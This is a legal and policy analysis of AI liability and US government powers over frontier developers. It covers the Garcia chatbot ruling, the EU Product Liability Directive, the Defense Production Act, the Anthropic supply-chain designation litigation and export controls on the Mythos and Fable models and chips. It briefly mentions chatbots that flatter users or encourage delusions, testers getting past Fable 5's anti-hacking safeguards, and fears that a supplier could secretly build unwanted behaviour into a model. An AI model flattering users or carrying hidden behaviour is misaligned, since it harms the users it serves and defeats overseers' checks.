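In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she said the company could assert its users' right to receive information. The distinction between design and ideas is workable for age checks but much harder to apply to a model that flatters people or encourages delusions, because those design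 flaws appear only in the model's words.

The parties in Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges may ignore it. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

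Suppose the imaginary company's chatbot, released in September 2027, gives a woman in Spain medical advice that injures her. She does not have to prove carelessness, only a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The directive helps her in three steps:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This might include test results from the Model Report, which she could not otherwise see.
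2. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. A breach of the AI Act's safety duties might trigger the second, but the company could argue that rules for models are not requirements for the finished product. It could also argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble still says that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether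 a chatbot that generates dangerous advice is defective software or a source of bad information.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. The directive would therefore not compensate Hugging Face for an intrusion, or an applicant whom a recruitment tool unfairly rejected. A separate proposal to make negligence claims over AI easier might have helped some of those left out, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

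If the Spanish firm builds a product on the American model, the injured person may be able to sue both companies, because the maker of a defective component is also liable. The firm should settle who pays in its contract with the American company. This liability could give the American company a stronger reason to share safety information than its documentation duties under the AI Act do.

### How copyright suits changed developers' conduct

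Private claims have already cost one frontier developer more than any AI Act fine to date. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission, covered Anthropic's training on books but not its keeping a library of pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

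The sum makes sense given that American copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which put the theoretical maximum at about $72 billion. The plaintiffs did not have to prove lost sales for each book, and they could sue as one class. Parents who sue over a child's death have neither advantage, because each family must prove its own injury and causation.

The settlement gave developers a strong reason to check where they get their data. It did not stop Anthropic from training on books or require it to delete a model, and it covered only past conduct. Litigation can also force disclosure. In a suit by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

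Safety lawsuits have also had some effect. Within months of the Raine suit, and without any new statute, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. The company made this change voluntarily and remained free to reverse it. Thubron reports that it relaxed other mental health restrictions a month later.

### Why liability fits catastrophes badly

Liability works reasonably well when the victim can be identified, the company can pay for the harm, and similar cases are common enough for companies to learn what carelessness costs. A rare catastrophe may meet none of these conditions.

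The amount a company can pay limits how much liability encourages it to prevent accidents. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million. A company that cared only about profit would spend up to $100 million a year on preventing the accident, a tenth of what would be worthwhile for society.

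Causation would also be difficult to prove. If terrorists used a model to help make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorists' crime broke the chain of causation, and that they could have found the information elsewhere. Even a successful lawsuit would come too late to help the people killed.

Compulsory insurance partly addresses the first problem. Insurers charge premiums before anything goes wrong and can offer lower ones in return for better safeguards. But they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and none could pay $1 trillion. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by combining compulsory insurance with a shared industry fund and a cap on total liability, leaving Congress to decide how to handle losses above the cap.

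The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to charge developers for catastrophes they could never pay for. In the example, $900 billion of the damage would go unpaid. If 1,000 smaller accidents of the same kind happened for every catastrophe, a court would add $900 million to the award in each one:

extra damages = unpaid loss ÷ smaller accidents per catastrophe = $900 billion ÷ 1,000

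The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the proposal faces a constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damage will be lawful. If the smaller accident caused $5 million of harm, the extra damages would be 180 times that. A court would also need a credible estimate of how often small accidents turn into large ones. Some catastrophes may have no smaller version, so no one could bring the earlier lawsuit.

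## Using US defence and procurement powers

The US government can also act on a frontier developer before anyone suffers harm, using its defence powers over industry or its position as a customer. Its main power over industry comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the President direct private companies in the interest of "national defense". Congress has repeatedly widened that term, and the Act now also covers emergencies such as pandemics and cyberattacks. As a customer, the government chooses what to buy and on what terms, and can exclude suppliers it considers a security risk.

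### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed after 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence act then extended it to September 2026, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense records. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it until 2031. By August, no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

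Whether the DPA has remained in force since 30 September 2026 is less certain. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* describes a stopgap law, signed on 2 September, that extended various expiring programmes, possibly including the DPA, until 11 December. President Trump evidently considers the Act in force, because on 22 October he used it to allow financial incentives for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A company that receives an order under the DPA should still check the expiry date first. The power to demand information and most of the power over contracts end on that date, although section 708, on voluntary agreements, does not expire.

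### Demands for information under section 705

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department uses this power mostly to survey industries that matter for defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the department's last survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put the power to a new use by requiring regular reports from developers of the largest models. Developers had to report how they trained a model and protected the training run, who held the weights and how they secured them, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. The order did not name section 705, but its wording and the department's later statements suggested that this was its legal basis. The department announced on social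 media that it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, without publishing any details.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists objected that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's memo calls these arguments legally dubious. A duty to report does not prevent production, and section 705 requires only that the President consider the information necessary or appropriate for administering the Act.

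The stronger objection was that the reporting duty would continue indefinitely in peacetime, whereas earlier surveys had recorded an industry's state at one moment, usually for a limited purpose. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on business owners. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how far the 2023 order departed from earlier practice.

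No court appears to have ruled on the reporting duty before Trump revoked the order that imposed it on 20 January 2025. Congress had not changed section 705, so a later president could issue a new order demanding the same reports. The duty took about three months to start, and a president could end it with one signature, so developers can expect any reporting scheme that Congress has not written into law to start and end as quickly.

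### Agreements between rivals under section 708

Competitors risk an antitrust suit if they agree to delay products or limit research. Under section 708, the President can approve a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, which gives companies that carry it out a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. The memo suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even pause or pace the growth of training runs.

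The last of these is now plausible. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, the kind of arrangement for which companies might want antitrust protection.

However, the government cannot use section 708 to make a company join an agreement, and a developer that stayed out could overtake the ones that slowed down. The companies also need the President's approval, so they could not use the section to slow down together if the administration objected.

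### Priorities and allocations under Title I

Title I of the DPA contains two powers over contracts and supplies. The priorities power lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. Officials mark each order "DO" or "DX". DX orders come first, then DO orders, then unmarked orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used this power to obtain masks and ventilators. The allocations power goes further and lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities directly, but no president has used it since the Cold War.

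In a crisis, the government could use the priorities power to get cloud computing or chips ahead of private buyers. The memo also considers a more ambitious use of Title I: allocating scarce chips only to developers that met the government's safety conditions. This would amount to a partial licensing system, and the memo calls it unprecedentedly aggressive.

It would also be hard to justify under the Act's conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A severe chip shortage might meet both conditions, but a finding that a model is dangerous would meet neither. The House bill would narrow the priorities power further by requiring a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public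 health emergency.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's own order on frontier models relies on cooperation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold. They had 60 days, until 1 August.
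2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models meet the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. The government must protect the model and the developer's confidential information.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government, before any broad release.

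The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Unlike the 2023 reporting duty, which used a compute threshold, this order relies on a secret capability test. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test, but it also makes release dates harder to plan. Companies may also need staff with security clearances to discuss the results. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would fall outside the process.

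The Commerce Department soon exempted some trusted partners from its binding licence requirement for Mythos 5. The trusted-partner category, which began in a voluntary scheme, thus helped determine who could lawfully use the model.

### When a request becomes coercive

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages after the administration asked it in June to hold the model back. The agencies were still within the 60 days they had to design the framework. No statute required OpenAI to agree, and the executive order set no penalty for refusing.

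Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out of the framework may still be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as a trusted partner. Withholding such benefits is ordinary bargaining, and most companies would accept that a customer may prefer cooperative suppliers. But a request is harder to call voluntary when the official making it can also punish the company.

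American courts have a test for when government pressure on a company becomes unlawful coercion, but it applies only to speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech. Judges consider the official's tone and wording, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences. OpenAI would first have to show that delaying a model suppresses speech, and it is unsettled whether it does.

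From its wording, the request to OpenAI seems to have been voluntary, but the circumstances make that less convincing. That same month, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's models, ten days after the President had disclaimed any licensing power in his order. The disclaimer covered only that order and did not limit the department's export powers. An administration that wanted developers to feel free to refuse could promise not to use its other powers against those that did.

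### How a contract dispute led to a designation

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, openly threatened Anthropic. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the defence department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

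On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, and doing so would have raised difficult legal questions. The priorities power lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders, but the dispute with Anthropic was about the terms of use, not delay. A court would have had to decide whether the power to demand priority includes the power to remove a supplier's conditions. If the department had also wanted a model trained to behave differently, it would have been demanding a product that did not yet exist.

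Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

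The formal letters followed in early March. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of the powers cited in the letters was public. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had ever received such a designation.

### What the two statutes require

The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

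| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 defence act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What an exclusion can cover | Defense Department national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Risk it addresses | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Includes a risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
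| Where a company can challenge it | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days of notice |
| Anthropic's result so far | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence.

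Section 4713 has its own rules on giving a company notice and a chance to respond. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that court challenges under the section bypass the district court.

### The arguments about Anthropic

The department set out its case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that a supplier with its own views on warfare could not have a veto over military operations. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could phone for an exception to its restrictions when it needed one. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

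His main technical fear was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a battle. The government stopped pressing that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. This is a more serious concern, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned.

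Anthropic replied that the department tests every new version before using it and decides when to install it. The company had stated its restrictions openly and had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. It argued that officials were punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, without giving it a chance to answer their concerns. It expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect.

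The government's behaviour also helped Anthropic's case. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the administration was still working out how to adopt the company's Mythos model while its lawyers defended the designation.

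### What the California court decided

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim and decided to make the block permanent. She concluded that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. Michael's office, rather than the intelligence under secretary's, had written the risk assessment, and the record contained no discussion of milder measures. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

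Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She distinguished between the government as a customer and as a sovereign. A customer gets more leeway, and Lin stressed that the department could choose another AI supplier. But an order that cuts a company off from every agency and from private firms, issued on social media as a public example, is an exercise of sovereign power. The government would have lost even under the more lenient rules for a customer, because such broad measures went far beyond the risk it described.

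The government won one substantial point. Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its separate claim that the President lacked any authority to tell agencies to stop using the company's products.

### What the appeals court decided

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict.

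On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for it, as reported in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They noted that Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company objects to, and held that the department could reasonably fear further restrictions. They accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but read "otherwise manipulate" as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

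ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's honest and open restrictions are not such a risk under the law.

The two statutes' different wording partly explains why the courts disagreed, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, and the wording of a procurement statute cannot explain that. The courts also differed on procedure. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority considered the department's procedural failings harmless because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin refused to assume that about the section 3252 process. Her approach is safer because an official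 could otherwise avoid a duty to listen by showing that he had already decided.

The majority's reading also has consequences for developers other than Anthropic. Leading developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and the EU's code of practice treats such refusals as a possible safeguard. If built-in restrictions can make a supplier a risk whatever its motives, a developer could lose its defence business because of this training. The department's defenders can justify buying from another supplier by arguing that soldiers need equipment that works when they use it, and that losing a customer is a normal consequence of selling a product with limits. That argument is a weaker reason for also barring other contractors from using the product in their work for the department.

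### The designation since September

The department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and Lin's judgment blocks agencies from enforcing the wider ban.

In the California case, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing software for the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But those statements concerned the designation that Lin later struck down, so contractors should ask the department whether the same limits apply to the one still in force.

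Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before all its judges if necessary, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

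## Using US export controls

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court, the Commerce Department used a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to stop the company from serving foreigners. The department had often used its export powers to restrict AI chips, but never to restrict who could use a model over the internet.

### How the Act works

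Three departments share American export law, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025). The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, controls items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. To find out whether it needs a licence, a company has to answer four questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover commodities, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. They leave out most information that its owner has already published.
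2. Is the company exporting it? Sending an item abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
3. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has a classification number, and the entry and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence.
4. Who will use the item, and for what? Even an unlisted item needs a licence for certain uses and users, such as a missile programme.

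A deemed export can happen by e-mail, during a factory tour or through "computer access", according to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association. The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

The bureau can skip most of these questions by sending an is-informed letter to one company. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from going to particular Chinese buyers, and the letters often come before a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

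A company that disagrees with the bureau has few grounds for challenging it in court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review. Courts can generally still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but these are harder to win than an ordinary challenge to an agency's reasoning. Cremean expects courts to uphold export decisions. The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* less useful to challengers, because the Supreme Court based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger could reply that judges were interpreting statutes for themselves long before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act.

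### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Then another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that testers had found a way past the safeguards.

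*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could have let people operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the testers had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

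Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, signed on 12 June, required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or deemed export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries might use the models, but gave no evidence for it.

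The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide, including for Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers who could have fixed the problem.

Company engineers then met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign staff or to its own foreign staff. The public still could not use Fable 5, although its safeguards were stronger than those of Mythos 5. Officials could name everyone who would get Mythos 5, which they could not do for a public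 product.

Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but the letter did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

The department dropped the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to public use the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes one effect on allies. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days.

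Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, then dropped the case once it had access again. Its lawyer said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on that question. Anthropic had the most at stake, but it had good reason not to sue officials it was negotiating with every day.

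### Whether a model is "technology"

The letter required a licence for the "Mythos or Fable models", whereas the bureau's earlier control had covered only weights. The Act defines "technology" as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, where the regulations use the word "required". Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify the items for which these models were supposedly necessary. The regulations do list "models" among the forms of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and offers the government little support.

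The government has a much better argument about weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit. BIS classified some weights as technology in January 2025. But customers never receive Anthropic's weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees who could open the files but left the public service running.

The government could instead argue that the model's answers are technology. If a model writes something that a person needs to build or use controlled hacking tools, the user has plainly received it. This argument is good for a small share of answers but poor for the rest, since a German customer who asks for help with a cover letter receives nothing of military value. To justify stopping the whole service, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate these answers from the rest. The case would then depend on how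 well the filters worked, and judges tend to defer to officials on such technical questions when national security is at stake.

Anthropic might have argued that the models were already public, since the regulations exclude published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible defense. It seems weaker than that, because Anthropic had released a service, not a copy of the model. The defense also conflicts with the company's best argument, which is that customers never receive the model when they use it. If that is true, giving customers access can hardly count as publishing the model.

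### Whether API access is an export

Suppose the imaginary American company deals with foreigners in four ways.

| What the company does | On BIS's earlier opinions | On the theory of the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server in Ireland | Export | Export |
| Lets a Canadian engineer in California open the weights | Deemed export, if weights are technology | Deemed export |
| Lets a customer in Germany send prompts | Not an export | Export |
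| Lets a Canadian customer in Boston send prompts | Not an export | Deemed export |

The last two rows include most of the foreigners whom the June order affected. In those cases, BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 all favour Anthropic, and they were still on its website in June 2026. BIS advised that a cloud computing provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also explained in 2016 that a "release" must reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access does not count. The engineer who opens the weights probably meets that test, while the customer in Boston sees only text.

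A bill in Congress also suggests that BIS lacks power over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of items that the regulations cover. BIS had campaigned for the bill, which is awkward for the Commerce Department because it later acted as if it already had the power. Courts give little weight to bills that haven't become law, though, and the government could argue that Congress was only making an existing power explicit.

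The government's best legal reply is that distillation lets someone copy part of a model's ability from its answers alone. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this, which it calls extraction. A court might reasonably ask why the company describes the same access as harmless when the government wants to regulate it.

However, the deemed-export rule covers only source code and technology. Giving a foreigner in Boston a program's object code is therefore not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of laborious copying is not enough to trigger the rule for object code, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a model. Distillation also takes a massive number of queries, so it could justify limits on heavy users but hardly a ban on a tourist who asks one question.

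The government could also argue that the old opinions do not apply because they concerned customers who ran ordinary software on somebody else's computers. A frontier model can give customers technical knowledge they did not have, including ways to break into a network. Mayer Brown, which is sceptical of the order overall, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. That is a good reason to change the old position, but the letter did not say that the department was doing so.

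### Section 4817 and the missing process

The first legal ground in the letter, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), directs the department to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section allows the department to impose interim controls, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence, so a letter to one company is an acceptable form. It also supports a worldwide order, because it requires a licence at least for exports to embargoed countries and allows the department to go further.

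The difficulty is that subsection (a) lets the department control only technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. The officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread.

Kessler told the House committee that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but not necessarily is-informed letters. He seems to be right about letters in general. But section 4817 has its own procedure, so the government would need to show that somebody had already followed that procedure.

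It could point out that officials flagged AI as an emerging technology years ago. This ground depends mainly on whether that is enough. A category as broad as AI includes spam filters and chess programs, and nobody can sensibly apply the three considerations to it. A court that took the procedure seriously would want officials to identify something narrower, such as models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. But a court might accept the broad category if it deferred to the executive on security.

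### Section 744.22 and the named countries

The second ground, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), needs no such process. BIS may require a licence for "specific" exports of any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in one of the listed countries will use it or obtain it through diversion. The list includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Canada or Germany.

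The government can point to the word "diversion" and answer that the list limits where the item might end up, not who receives it first. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore, and a provider that cannot tell who is behind an account cannot exclude users from the listed countries without excluding others too. This argument would justify requiring a licence for some customers outside those countries, particularly resellers and anonymous accounts.

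It doesn't cover every foreign person. If it did, neither the list nor the word "specific" would limit anything, because almost any item could reach China through somebody. The order also applied to a British engineer at Anthropic's offices, and the letter gave no reason to think such a person would pass the model to a listed country.

A narrower letter would have been easier to defend. It could have required a licence for copies of the weights anywhere, and for API access by users in the listed countries and by intermediaries likely to serve them. Screening customers by location is easier than screening them by citizenship, so Anthropic might have kept the models available in the United States. The narrower letter would still have depended on a court accepting that API access is an export.

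### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security had tried to control models in a more orderly way before. Its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, generally called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of the largest closed models. It also created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with lighter treatment for 18 favoured countries and caps for many others. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog.

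Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced by press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. A press release does not repeal a rule, so the rule remained in the regulations. Pillsbury notes that companies had to guess the risk of ignoring it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

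Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, rented time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS had warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese customers could be a red flag for military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the warning did not create a licence requirement.

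The rule of November 2026 created one. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies, or companies from 21 other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. For a single chip, the measure is:

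TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,832. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is a small cluster by frontier AI standards. Training the imaginary company's 400-billion-parameter model on 758 of these chips would take about three years at the half speed assumed for it. The AI Diffusion Rule had let each customer import more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, it takes only 223 to exceed the threshold.

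### What the November rule requires of data centres

Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 600 H100 chips to one Chinese company. The chips total about 9.5 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence under this provision. If it then rents 200 more to a second Chinese company, the total rises to about 12.7 million and it needs a licence from the bureau, even though the chips have not moved and it may have bought them from somebody else. The operator would still need the licence if it split the customers between two sites that share workloads, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

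The seller is also expected to collect the results of the checks that the data centre runs on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review (2026) adds that the seller must warn the buyer that any later change to a restricted use needs permission. Holland & Knight finds that the duty also covers a customer from another country who is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

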